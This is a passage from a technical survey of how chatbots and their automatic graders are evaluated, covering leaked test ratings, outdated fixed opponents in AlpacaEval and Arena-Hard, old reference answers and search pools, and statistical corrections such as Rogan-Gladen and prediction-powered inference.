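Suppose a judge gets 900 of 1,000 verdicts right, including all 200 that leaked. Marking those 200 wrong lowers its accuracy from 90% to 70%. This is a worst case, because the judge might have got many of them right without the leak. Excluding the leaked examples gives 700 out of 800, or 87.5%, which is a better estimate if they were about as hard as the rest. Neither method detects ratings that a model has learned from but can't reproduce.

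### Using fresh ratings to detect a leak

New ratings avoid this problem if researchers collect them after the grader is trained and keep them private until they have tested it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) acknowledges that its test data could leak and notes that researchers can add new human preferences at any time. *RewardBench 2* (2025) took about 70% of its prompts from previously unseen human requests and paired them with responses that reflect the range of current models. But if researchers replace the prompts and responses together, a lower score could mean either that the old ratings had leaked or that the new responses are harder to grade.

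To tell these apart, researchers could have the same people rate three groups of responses. The correlations in this example are invented.

| Responses | Could the judge have seen ratings of them? | Correlation with new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Published responses from old chatbots | Yes | 0.60 |
| Unpublished responses from the same chatbots | No | 0.50 |
| Responses from current chatbots | No | 0.45 |

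The drop from 0.60 to 0.50 suggests a leak, because the chatbots and raters are the same. The further drop to 0.45 reflects the change of chatbots, including any range restriction. Collecting new ratings only for the published responses wouldn't be enough, because new raters would agree with many of the old ratings, and a judge that had memorized the old ones would still do well.

For the second group, researchers would have to run the old chatbots on new but similar prompts. They can do this with DialoGPT and BlenderBot, which are publicly available, but not with Meena, which Google never released. They would also need a large sample. With 300 responses per group, the margin of error for the difference between 0.60 and 0.50 is about 0.11, so they could miss a leak of that size. With 1,000 per group, it falls to about 0.06.

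## Old opponents, reference answers and answer pools in scoring current chatbots

Old outputs can mislead developers through the graders that researchers test or train on them. Some benchmarks also use old outputs directly to score chatbots. The old output may be an opponent for the chatbot to beat, a reference answer for it to resemble, or part of a pool of search results that people have already judged. An old opponent tends to raise a current chatbot's score, while old references and pools can lower it.

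### How an old opponent hides differences between strong chatbots

Comparing every pair of chatbots takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of chatbots. Many benchmarks instead compare each chatbot's responses with stored responses from one fixed opponent. An LLM judge picks the better response to each prompt, and the chatbot's score is its win rate, the share of prompts on which it wins.

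Suppose chatbot A beats an old opponent 95% of the time and chatbot B beats it 97% of the time. They look only two points apart. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning contest results into ratings, predicts how they would do against each other. It gives each chatbot a strength s, and the probability that chatbot i beats chatbot j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Under this model, dividing B's odds of beating the old opponent by A's gives B's odds of beating A. A's odds are 95 to 5, or 19, and B's are 97 to 3, or about 32.3. The ratio is 1.70, so B should win 1.70 / 2.70, or about 63%, of direct contests. The same two-point gap means much less near the middle of the scale:

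| Win rates against the old opponent | Predicted win rate of the better chatbot in direct contests |
|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 52% |
| 80% and 82% | 53% |
| 95% and 97% | 63% |
| 97% and 99% | 75% |

If the model holds, using the old opponent doesn't change the order of the chatbots. A 97% win rate accurately describes contests with that opponent, but it misleads readers who take it as a measure of general quality or assume that a two-point difference in win rate is always small.

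Chance also matters more when win rates are near 100%. A loses on only 5% of prompts and B on 3%, so they get the same verdict on at least 92%, and only the remaining prompts help tell them apart. If each win rate comes from 805 prompts and their chance errors are independent, the true figure behind the predicted 63% could be between about 50% and 74%. Comparing A and B directly on the same prompts would give a margin of error of about three points.

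### AlpacaEval before and after its change of opponent

AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions, began in 2023 with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the fixed opponent. On January 3, 2024, its developers replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo to make the test harder and closer to the state of the art. The table combines AlpacaEval's early figures with one from *Reflection-Tuning* (2023) and the later results in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024).

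| Chatbot | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude 2 | 91.4% | 17.2% | 28.2% |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% |

GPT-4 went from winning almost every contest to losing most of them. Its stored responses were apparently the same, since their average length is identical in the old and new results. The developers changed the judge at the same time as the opponent, so the new opponent isn't the only cause of the drop. The old judge, GPT-4, picked a winner, while the new one, GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that each response is better.

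The leaderboard gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2 changed much as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. It grew from 3.9 points to 6.4, or 9.9 after the length adjustment, but the two chatbots' relative strength hardly changed. The win rates imply that GPT-4 would beat Claude 2 in 66% of direct contests on the old results, 60% on the new ones and 61% on the adjusted ones.

A strong opponent also compresses differences, but among weak chatbots. On the March 2024 leaderboard, the bottom five all had unadjusted win rates between 1.8% and 3.5%. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) compared several training methods, and all its models scored low against GPT-4 Turbo, so it used the model from an earlier stage of training as the opponent instead.

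Some of the old opponent's weakness was stylistic. Its responses were on average less than a quarter as long as GPT-4's, and the original judge preferred the longer response in 68% of comparisons where the lengths clearly differed, only slightly more often than human annotators did (64%). Length can still change a score a great deal. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard responses rose from 50% to 64.3%, and it fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

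To correct for this, they fitted a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model, with extra terms for the difference in length and the difficulty of each instruction. Setting the length difference to zero gives the adjusted win rate, which for GPT-4 Turbo varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Developers could also use the formula to estimate any chatbot's win rate against any other on the leaderboard, including a newer opponent, without running new contests.

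Other systems soon beat the new opponent as well. A leaderboard from May 2024, reproduced in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024), has five entries with adjusted win rates above 50%, including GPT-4o at 57.5%. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* (2026), a company's guide to the benchmark, the official leaderboard has not been updated since December 2024. It therefore includes none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

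### Choosing an opponent for Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard, a test built from difficult user requests, also uses a fixed opponent. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a similar earlier test, Arena Bench, which used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as the opponent. The Arena-Hard results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* use the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 0.79 against that opponent and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.71. These are averages of graded verdicts, not win rates, so they can't be compared directly with AlpacaEval's figures. But they show that the best scores against an opponent about 18 months old aren't always close to the maximum. Harder prompts may have kept these scores down, because even strong chatbots can fail on them.

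Researchers also choose their own opponents. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the opponent in Arena-Hard. Two papers may therefore report Arena-Hard scores measured against very different models.

To find out which opponents work best, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. For each opponent, they ranked the models by win rate and compared the result with a ranking based on contests between all 231 pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings differed from the full one by these amounts:

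| Fixed opponent | Position among the 22 models | Kendall's τ with the full ranking | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Middle | 0.957 | about 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Near the bottom | 0.827 | about 20 |
| o3 | Top | 0.818 | about 21 |

The strongest and weakest opponents gave the least accurate rankings because most models received the same verdict against them. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not show which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared verdicts between pairs of models and found that they differed in only 45% of cases when o3 was the opponent, compared with 61% when the opponent was o3-mini.

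These percentages determine how many prompts a test needs. A test needs about 617 prompts on which the two verdicts differ to detect that one chatbot is better when it wins 55% of them. That means about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the opponent and 1,010 with o3-mini, but Arena-Hard has only 750.

An outdated opponent is like Llama 4 Maverick in this experiment because nearly every current chatbot beats it. The effect could be larger for a truly old model, since all 22 models were from roughly the same period. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that developers must switch to a stronger opponent when they compare stronger chatbots.

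A better opponent won't correct the judge's own mistakes. Even the ranking based on all pairs correlated only moderately with human votes from Chatbot Arena (τ of about 0.5). Those votes came from different prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### When one strength score is not enough

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single number can describe each chatbot's strength. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should usually prefer A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AlpacaEval's instructions. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the figure was 21% to 23% in every case.

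The inconsistencies mostly cancelled out over the whole test. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the researchers found no three models that beat one another in a circle on average. But the size of each win depended on the opponent, and changing the opponent could reorder the leaderboard. The predicted 63% for chatbots A and B is therefore an estimate that only a direct contest could confirm.

Xu and colleagues then ranked 20 models by having every model face every other. This raised Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.821, with a fixed opponent, to 0.863. The gain is modest for the extra work, because a new model must face every model already on the leaderboard. The researchers also tested matching a new model only with opponents of similar strength. This gave nearly the same results and would need about five opponents on a leaderboard of 20 models.

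### Live contests between current chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, compares chatbots with each other instead of with a fixed opponent. A user sends a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better response, and the site converts many votes into ratings. On the commonly used Elo scale, a chatbot with a 63% chance of beating another is rated about 92 points higher. A difference of two percentage points in win rate against an old opponent could therefore be easy to see on a live leaderboard.

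The opponents also change as companies release new models. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site added Mistral Large 4 to its text leaderboard on October 8, 2026. A chatbot can't keep a high rating just by beating models from 2023, because the ratings account for each opponent's strength.

Fixed opponents can still produce an overall ranking similar to Chatbot Arena's. Dubois and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the Arena ranking and AlpacaEval's length-adjusted ranking across 38 models. The agreement may be weaker among the few best chatbots because their scores span a narrower range, and an outdated opponent obscures the differences between these chatbots the most.

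Live contests have their own biases. Users may vote for an attractive style over factual accuracy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies' best scores appear to rise with the number of models they release and the number of contests those models enter. That pattern doesn't prove unfairness, since companies with more resources may build better chatbots.

### How old reference answers can lower a score

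Using old chatbot responses as opponents can raise a current system's score, because they are easier to beat. Using them as reference answers can lower it, because a better response may lose points for differing from the reference. This second problem is clearest with graders that count shared words, such as BLEU and ROUGE.

| Response | Correct? | Words shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "The last train leaves at seven." | No | 5 of 6 |
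| "It departs at 11 pm from platform two." | Yes | 1 of 8 |

However good a response is, it can't score higher on word overlap than an exact copy of the reference. This is true of references of any age, but it matters more as chatbots improve. When most chatbots wrote much worse than people, as in the Topical-Chat half of USR, a difference from the human reply was often a fault. A current chatbot's response may differ because it is clearer or more complete.

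LLM judges don't rely on counting words, but they can still depend on old answers. Arena Bench gave its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, a reference answer to each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo had written those references itself after seeing its own responses and those of an early GPT-4 and Claude 1. If a reference contains a mistake that a newer chatbot avoids, the judge might mark the newer chatbot's correct response as wrong. Dietz and colleagues quote the search researcher Ian Soboroff, who similarly warns that labels written by an LLM risk "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance".

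Translation researchers now try to limit the effect of poor reference translations by combining automatic graders. For the 2025 WMT competition, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) averaged the scores of two trained graders that use human references and three graders that don't. Two of those three were LLM judges, built on GPT-4.1 and Command A. The paper explains that graders with references usually agree better with people if the references are good, while graders without them are less affected by poor ones.

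For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the ranking made an exception and used only chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference in short sequences of letters and words, because nobody had established that the other graders were reliable in these languages. Overlap measures often agree poorly with people, but high-quality references were available. Dropping references could therefore make scores less reliable for some languages.

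The researchers couldn't afford human ratings for every system, so they used the automatic ranking to help choose which systems people would evaluate, typically 18 for each language pair. For the others, the automatic ranking was final. If a weak reference unfairly lowered a system's score, people might never see its translations and correct the mistake.

The results also show that a low score from a reference-based grader doesn't prove that the reference caused it. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the GPT-4.1 judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest score, but the combined ranking placed it eighth. The two graders that use references placed it ninth and thirteenth, and CometKiwi, a trained grader that doesn't use references, placed it even lower. Kocmi and colleagues warn that some systems had been optimized for the same automatic graders, which could have pushed those systems above Gemini.

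WMT's references were also written for the new test, so the competition doesn't isolate the effect of a reference's age. A direct test would collect human preferences between current outputs and old references, then check whether graders mark down the outputs that people prefer. The argument that old references lower current chatbots' scores is therefore based more on how the graders work than on a measured loss of points.

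### Relevant search results that nobody judged

Old judgments can also lower scores when a chatbot searches for information before answering. Developers often evaluate the search step separately by counting how many relevant documents it finds. People can't judge every document in a large collection for every query, so TREC, a series of search evaluations, uses pooling. Assessors judge only the documents that a selected group of systems ranked near the top. All other documents count as irrelevant, even though no assessor has read them.

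A newer system may find relevant documents that none of the older ones ranked highly. Suppose its top ten results for a query are as follows:

| Type of result | Number | Counted as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and already judged | 4 | 4 |
| Relevant but never judged | 3 | 0 |
| Not relevant | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

Seven of the ten results are relevant, but the system scores 4 out of 10 because three of those seven are not in the pool. An older system with five relevant results, all in the pool, scores 5 and ranks higher.

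How often this happens depends on the pool. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested TREC-8, a collection from 1999. Its assessors had judged 86,830 documents for 50 topics, drawn from the top 100 in each of 71 sets of search results. The researchers added results from three neural search systems, two keyword-based ones and 52 original entries that hadn't contributed to the pool. New assessors then judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents among the top 50 results.

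Only 158 of these documents, about 4%, were relevant. The rankings before and after the new judgments were almost identical (τ above 0.99), and no neural system moved by more than one place among the 134 entries. The old pool was therefore still fair for evaluating these newer systems, even though it was more than 20 years old.

Voorhees and colleagues attribute the result to the size and variety of the original pool. People had helped produce some of the 1999 results, for example by rewriting queries, and had found many relevant documents that automatic systems missed. The result may not apply to smaller pools or to today's best search systems. The three neural systems were competitive but not the best of their time, and the researchers hadn't trained them on this collection.

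*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) found larger effects on some newer datasets. The study divided search systems into six families. For each family in turn, it removed from the pool the results that only that family had found, as if the family had arrived after the judging, and measured the loss in nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit to relevant results ranked higher in the first ten.

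| Dataset | Largest loss in nDCG@10 | Pairs of systems that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.055 | 10 |
| FiQA | 0.033 | 8 |
| FinRAGBench-V | 0.012 | 1 |
| NQ | 0.008 | 0 |

The losses were smallest on NQ, where different families found more of the same documents. Having an LLM judge each new system's unjudged documents removed all 19 changes of order. The design made this largely predictable, since the LLM step restored the judgments the researchers had taken out. The result doesn't show that the LLM's verdicts match people's.

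Dietz and colleagues are more worried about old collections than the TREC-8 result alone would suggest. They argue that many are becoming less useful as search methods change, and recommend that researchers regularly add results from recent systems to the pools. They also point out that pooling works poorly for answers written by chatbots. When two search systems return the same document, one judgment covers both, but two chatbots rarely write identical answers. Changing a single word can make a correct answer wrong, so researchers can't safely reuse an old judgment for a new response.

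## Applying a grader's old error rates to new chatbots

Researchers often report a grader's raw verdicts as if they were a chatbot's true quality. A more careful developer might correct them using the grader's error rates on a test set. This assumes that the grader makes mistakes as often on the new chatbot's responses as on the stored responses in the test set. If the test set overstates the grader's accuracy on the new responses, the corrected results can overstate the chatbot's quality.

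### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. It uses the grader's sensitivity, the share of flawed responses that it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound responses that it passes. The share of all responses that the grader flags is

flagged rate = sensitivity × flaw rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − flaw rate)

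Solving for the flaw rate gives the correction:

flaw rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

Suppose a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 on old responses. On a new chatbot's responses, its sensitivity falls to 0.50 because the flaws are harder to spot, and its specificity rises to 0.95 because the sound responses are clearer. If 100 of the new chatbot's 1,000 responses are flawed, the grader flags 50 of those and 45 of the 900 sound ones, or 9.5% of all responses.

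| Error rates used | Calculation | Estimated flaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | (0.095 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 | −0.6% |
| New | (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.45 | 10% |

A negative flaw rate is impossible, so the developer would round it up to zero and conclude that the chatbot is flawless. Here the outdated correction gives a worse estimate than the raw figure of 9.5%, which was almost right because the 50 missed flaws and 45 false alarms nearly cancel out.

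### When old error rates make a chatbot look worse

Old error rates can also make a new chatbot look worse than it is. In each row of this table, 10% of the new chatbot's responses are flawed, and the developer assumes both rates are still 0.90.

| Sensitivity on new responses | Specificity on new responses | Flagged rate | Estimated flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 18% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 9.5% | −0.6% |
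| 0.50 | 0.90 | 14% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 23% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 27% | 21% |

In the last two rows, the grader rejects more sound responses than before, perhaps because the new chatbot writes in an unfamiliar style. The chatbot then looks worse than it is, even if the grader also misses half of the flaws.

The size of the mistake follows from the two formulas above:

error in the estimate = [flaw rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − flaw rate) × change in specificity] / old J

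When only 10% of responses are flawed, a change in specificity affects the measured flaw rate nine times as much as an equal change in sensitivity. A 40-point fall in sensitivity lowers the measured rate about as much as a 4.4-point rise in specificity. Researchers therefore can't conclude that graders overrate newer chatbots just because they miss more of the flaws in newer responses. They also need to know how often the graders reject sound responses.

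Even if a grader's error rates never change, its raw scores are biased by an amount that depends on the chatbot's quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. This grader overstates a chatbot's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it above that. A chatbot that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 87%, which shrinks the gap between them from 45 points to 27.

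### Borrowing one model's error rates for another

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the case where a developer has human labels for an existing model but none for its challenger. The existing model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and the challenger, Gemma 3 12B, both answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, so their true accuracy was known. An LLM judge read each model's reasoning, without the final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and applied those rates to both models' answers to the rest.

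The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last column uses prediction-powered inference, which requires labels for both models and is explained below.

| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
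| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

With both judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, borrowing Qwen's error rates gave a worse estimate of the difference than the raw verdicts did in all four subjects. With Mistral Large, the borrowed rates made the challenger look too weak in biology and mathematics and too strong in law and engineering. With Gemma 4 31B, they made it look too weak in biology, mathematics and law.

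In biology, the main cause was that Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It caught a similar share of their wrong answers, 39.5% for Qwen and 34.8% for Gemma. The correction used Qwen's error rates, so it treated most of the rejected Gemma answers as wrong and put Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%, when the true figure was 76.6%.

A developer who applies the same error rates to every chatbot can't correct a wrong ranking. Subtracting one estimate from another cancels the specificity terms, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. In biology, J was about 0.38 for Qwen, so the correction changed a difference of −12.7 to about −33, making a mistaken lead look larger.

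The law results show how far raw verdicts can overstate quality. Gemma was right on 33.4% of the questions, but Mistral Large accepted 72.3% of its answers. It overstated Qwen's accuracy by about as much, so the measured difference between the two models was almost exactly right. These figures may not be typical, because the judge wasn't shown the final answer, which made its task harder than ordinary grading.

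Fiedler recommends reporting which models the human labels came from, along with both error rates and J for each model being compared. A clear difference in J is a warning against using the same error rates for different models, but a similar J doesn't make sharing them safe. For example, if sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and specificity rises from 0.90 to 1.00, J stays at 0.80. Correcting with the old rates would then give an estimated flaw rate of −2.5% for a chatbot whose true rate is 10%.

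### What the correction assumes

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains accurate when the new data contain a different share of correct responses. This is useful because newer chatbots usually make fewer mistakes. But the correction works only if the judge's two error rates stay the same, which they consider realistic when the judge and prompt don't change. They acknowledge that differences in response length, style or type of prompt could change those rates.

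Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch a smaller share of stronger models' errors, so it is doubtful that a grader's old error rates apply to new chatbots. Applying a sensitivity measured on a weaker model could leave many of a stronger model's errors uncounted.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring a grader's error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the corrected results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows these rates to vary between groups. Separate error rates help if newer chatbots differ mainly by producing more responses of a familiar kind, such as long ones. But they can't show whether a new chatbot's long responses contain subtler mistakes than an old one's, unless people rate some of the new responses.

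Even correct error rates leave much uncertainty, because researchers estimate them from a limited number of human ratings. Dividing by J magnifies this uncertainty along with the score. In Lee and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models, but the 95% confidence intervals for their win rates were 18 to 27 points wide.

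A developer might get a more precise estimate by skipping the judge and averaging the human ratings. Suppose a judge is equally accurate on flawed and sound responses. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that it must be right about 85% of the time to improve on the human ratings alone, even when half the responses are flawed, and about 93% of the time when only 10% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on the human ratings, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

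### Prediction-powered inference

Checking whether old error rates still apply requires human ratings of the new chatbot's responses, which developers can then use to correct the grader directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for combining a small set of trusted measurements with many automatic predictions, without assuming anything about how the predictions were made.

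For a chatbot, the estimate is

average grader score on unrated responses + average of (human rating − grader score) on rated responses

The first term uses the grader's scores on thousands of responses, and the second is the grader's average error. For example, the grader might flag 9.5% of 10,000 responses that people haven't rated. If people find flaws in 10% of a rated sample and the grader flags 9.5% of the same sample, the correction is +0.5 percentage points and the estimate is 10%.

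The rated responses must come from the chatbot being evaluated and be a random sample of the same kind of responses as the unrated ones. If the developer instead reused ratings of an old chatbot that had flaws in 40% of its responses, the grader, with its old sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, would have flagged 42% of those responses. The correction would then subtract 2 points, making the new chatbot's estimated flaw rate 7.5% instead of 10%.

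Old ratings would give the wrong flaw rate even if the grader's error rates had stayed the same. The grader would then flag 18% of the new responses, and the old correction would give 16%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would correctly give 10%, because it allows for a change in the flaw rate. Fiedler shows that prediction-powered inference becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction when it is adapted to use another model's labels, so it also requires stable error rates.

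Developers can also give the grader less weight. They multiply its scores by the same weight in both terms, choosing the one that makes the estimate most precise. With a weight of 0, the estimate is the average human rating. The table compares methods for the new chatbot in the earlier example, using 200 human ratings and a very large number of unrated responses. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95.

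| Method | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | ±4.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction, with error rates from the 200 ratings | ±8.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | ±4.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (0.47) | ±3.7 |

At full weight, the grader adds slightly more noise than it removes. At the best weight, 158 human ratings with the grader are as informative as 200 without it, which is 21% fewer. This grader agrees with people on 90.5% of responses, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that far fewer human ratings will be needed.

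Prediction-powered inference is accurate on average over many random samples, but its estimate from any one sample can be far off. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Its 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, did not include the true difference. The most likely explanation is that the labelled third of the questions happened to favour Gemma.

### How many human ratings a grader saves

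Developers usually want to know which of two chatbots is better. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted prediction-powered inference to this question, using machine translation. Both systems translate the same texts, and people rate both translations of some of them. The estimated difference between the systems is

w × average difference in grader scores on unrated texts + average of (difference in human ratings − w × difference in grader scores) on rated texts

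where w is the weight. They proved that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader favours one system.

They tested it on six datasets from the 2022 to 2024 WMT translation competitions, each with 11 to 17 systems and more than 1,000 texts with human ratings. They treated the average over the full dataset as the true difference, then repeatedly drew samples of 20 to 200 texts with human ratings and 800 with the ratings hidden. When they used only GEMBA, an LLM-based grader, the 95% confidence intervals were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human ratings raised this to about 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human ratings alone.

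Gao and colleagues defined the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR) to compare graders. For each pair of systems, they calculate the difference in human ratings and the difference in grader scores on each text. They then square Pearson's correlation between the two sets of differences and average the result over all pairs. With plenty of unrated texts, a PPSR of 0.15 means that developers need about 15% fewer human ratings for the same precision. Squaring removes the sign, so even a grader that tends to score the worse translation higher can reduce the number of human ratings needed, once people have rated enough texts to reveal the pattern.

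| Dataset | Highest saving by any grader | Saving by BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

These savings are small even for graders that rank systems well. CometKiwi, the best grader for English-to-Chinese translation, gave systems average scores that had a correlation of 0.99 with those from people, but using it would save less than a fifth of the human ratings. A developer who saw only the correlation might think human ratings were no longer needed.

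With only 20 rated texts, the usual significance test found a difference between equal systems in up to 12.3% of simulations, instead of the intended 5%. A test based on randomly reversing the signs of the differences stayed close to 5%. Comparing systems on different texts made the estimates less precise in nearly every case, so developers should give both chatbots the same prompts. All the real data came from translation, so the savings may differ in conversation.

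### Why the saving shrinks as chatbots converge

Part of a grader's agreement with people comes from tracking which prompts are harder. If two chatbots answer the same prompt, subtracting one score from the other largely removes the effect of its difficulty. In Gao and colleagues' data, the average correlation with people was 0.27 to 0.43 on single scores, depending on the dataset, but only 0.17 to 0.25 on differences between two chatbots' scores.

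As chatbots converge, their responses to the same prompt also become more similar in quality. The real differences shrink, while the grader's errors may not, so the correlation falls through range restriction. If S is the original saving and u is the new spread of differences divided by the old one, the earlier range-restriction formula gives

new saving = Su² / (1 − S + Su²)

Halving the spread would reduce the 18.6% saving for English to Chinese to about 5%.

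Two chatbots can have nearly equal average scores and still do well on different prompts. The difference between their scores then still varies widely from prompt to prompt, so the percentage of ratings saved need not fall. The number saved may even rise, because a smaller average gap takes more ratings to detect. If the variation stays the same, halving the gap quadruples the ratings needed, so a 15% saving would spare people four times as many ratings. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a strong grader helps most with pairs that are hard to tell apart.

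### An upper limit on the saving

Before these experiments, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) had shown mathematically why the savings are often modest. The paper covers evaluations with two possible verdicts, such as right or wrong, in which people label a random sample of responses. In these evaluations, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than 1 / (1 − r²) labels, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones.

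They then considered a judge that agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the chatbot is right. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, this covers any judge with 50% to 90% agreement. Then r² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels required, even if it is run on millions more responses.

In the experiments, the savings were usually well below a factor of two. On MT-Bench, a chatbot test with expert ratings, they never reached that limit with GPT-4 as the judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they exceeded it only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability a judge assigned to each answer, rather than just its verdict, increased the savings, but they stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now outdated, but the mathematical limit also applies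 to newer judges.

High agreement doesn't remove the need for human labels either. A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time could overrate one chatbot by five points and underrate another by five. Without more information, its raw scores guarantee the right order only for chatbots more than ten points apart. Guaranteeing the order of two chatbots two points apart would require agreement above 99% for both.

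The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when a response is much easier to check than to produce, because a judge can then be more reliable than the chatbot it grades. Dorner and colleagues also note that larger savings are possible when there is enough data to train a specialized judge. Using a better method than simple random sampling to select the responses people rate could also help, but in their tests it rarely raised the saving above a factor of two at the frontier.

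## Building an evaluation set from current chatbots

To test whether a grader works on current chatbots, researchers need people to rate some of those chatbots' responses. Finding mistakes takes more reading than it did in 2020, because better chatbots make fewer of them. Mendonça and colleagues faced this problem when they built MEDAL to replace the old dialogue sets they had criticized. MEDAL, which they released in 2025 and revised in January 2026, covers casual conversation in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish.

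### Choosing the response generators

A test set for graders needs chatbots of different strengths, because strong ones alone would supply few flawed responses and weak ones mostly obvious errors. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families on computer tasks such as editing files and using websites. Because the agents differed in ability, the runs included 440 successes and 579 failures, enough of each to test a grader.

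The chatbots should also come from several developers, because LLM judges can favour models from their own family. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLM judges on pairs of responses in seven languages. The judge favoured the response generator in nine of 12 pairings where both came from the same family.

A benchmark can pair new human ratings with old chatbot responses. PRIMEAPE, which appeared in November 2026, collected new human preferences but took the responses to 100 of its 125 English instructions from AlpacaEval's stored outputs. It used the same models, including GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, for the other 25. The English comparisons make up 56% of the set.

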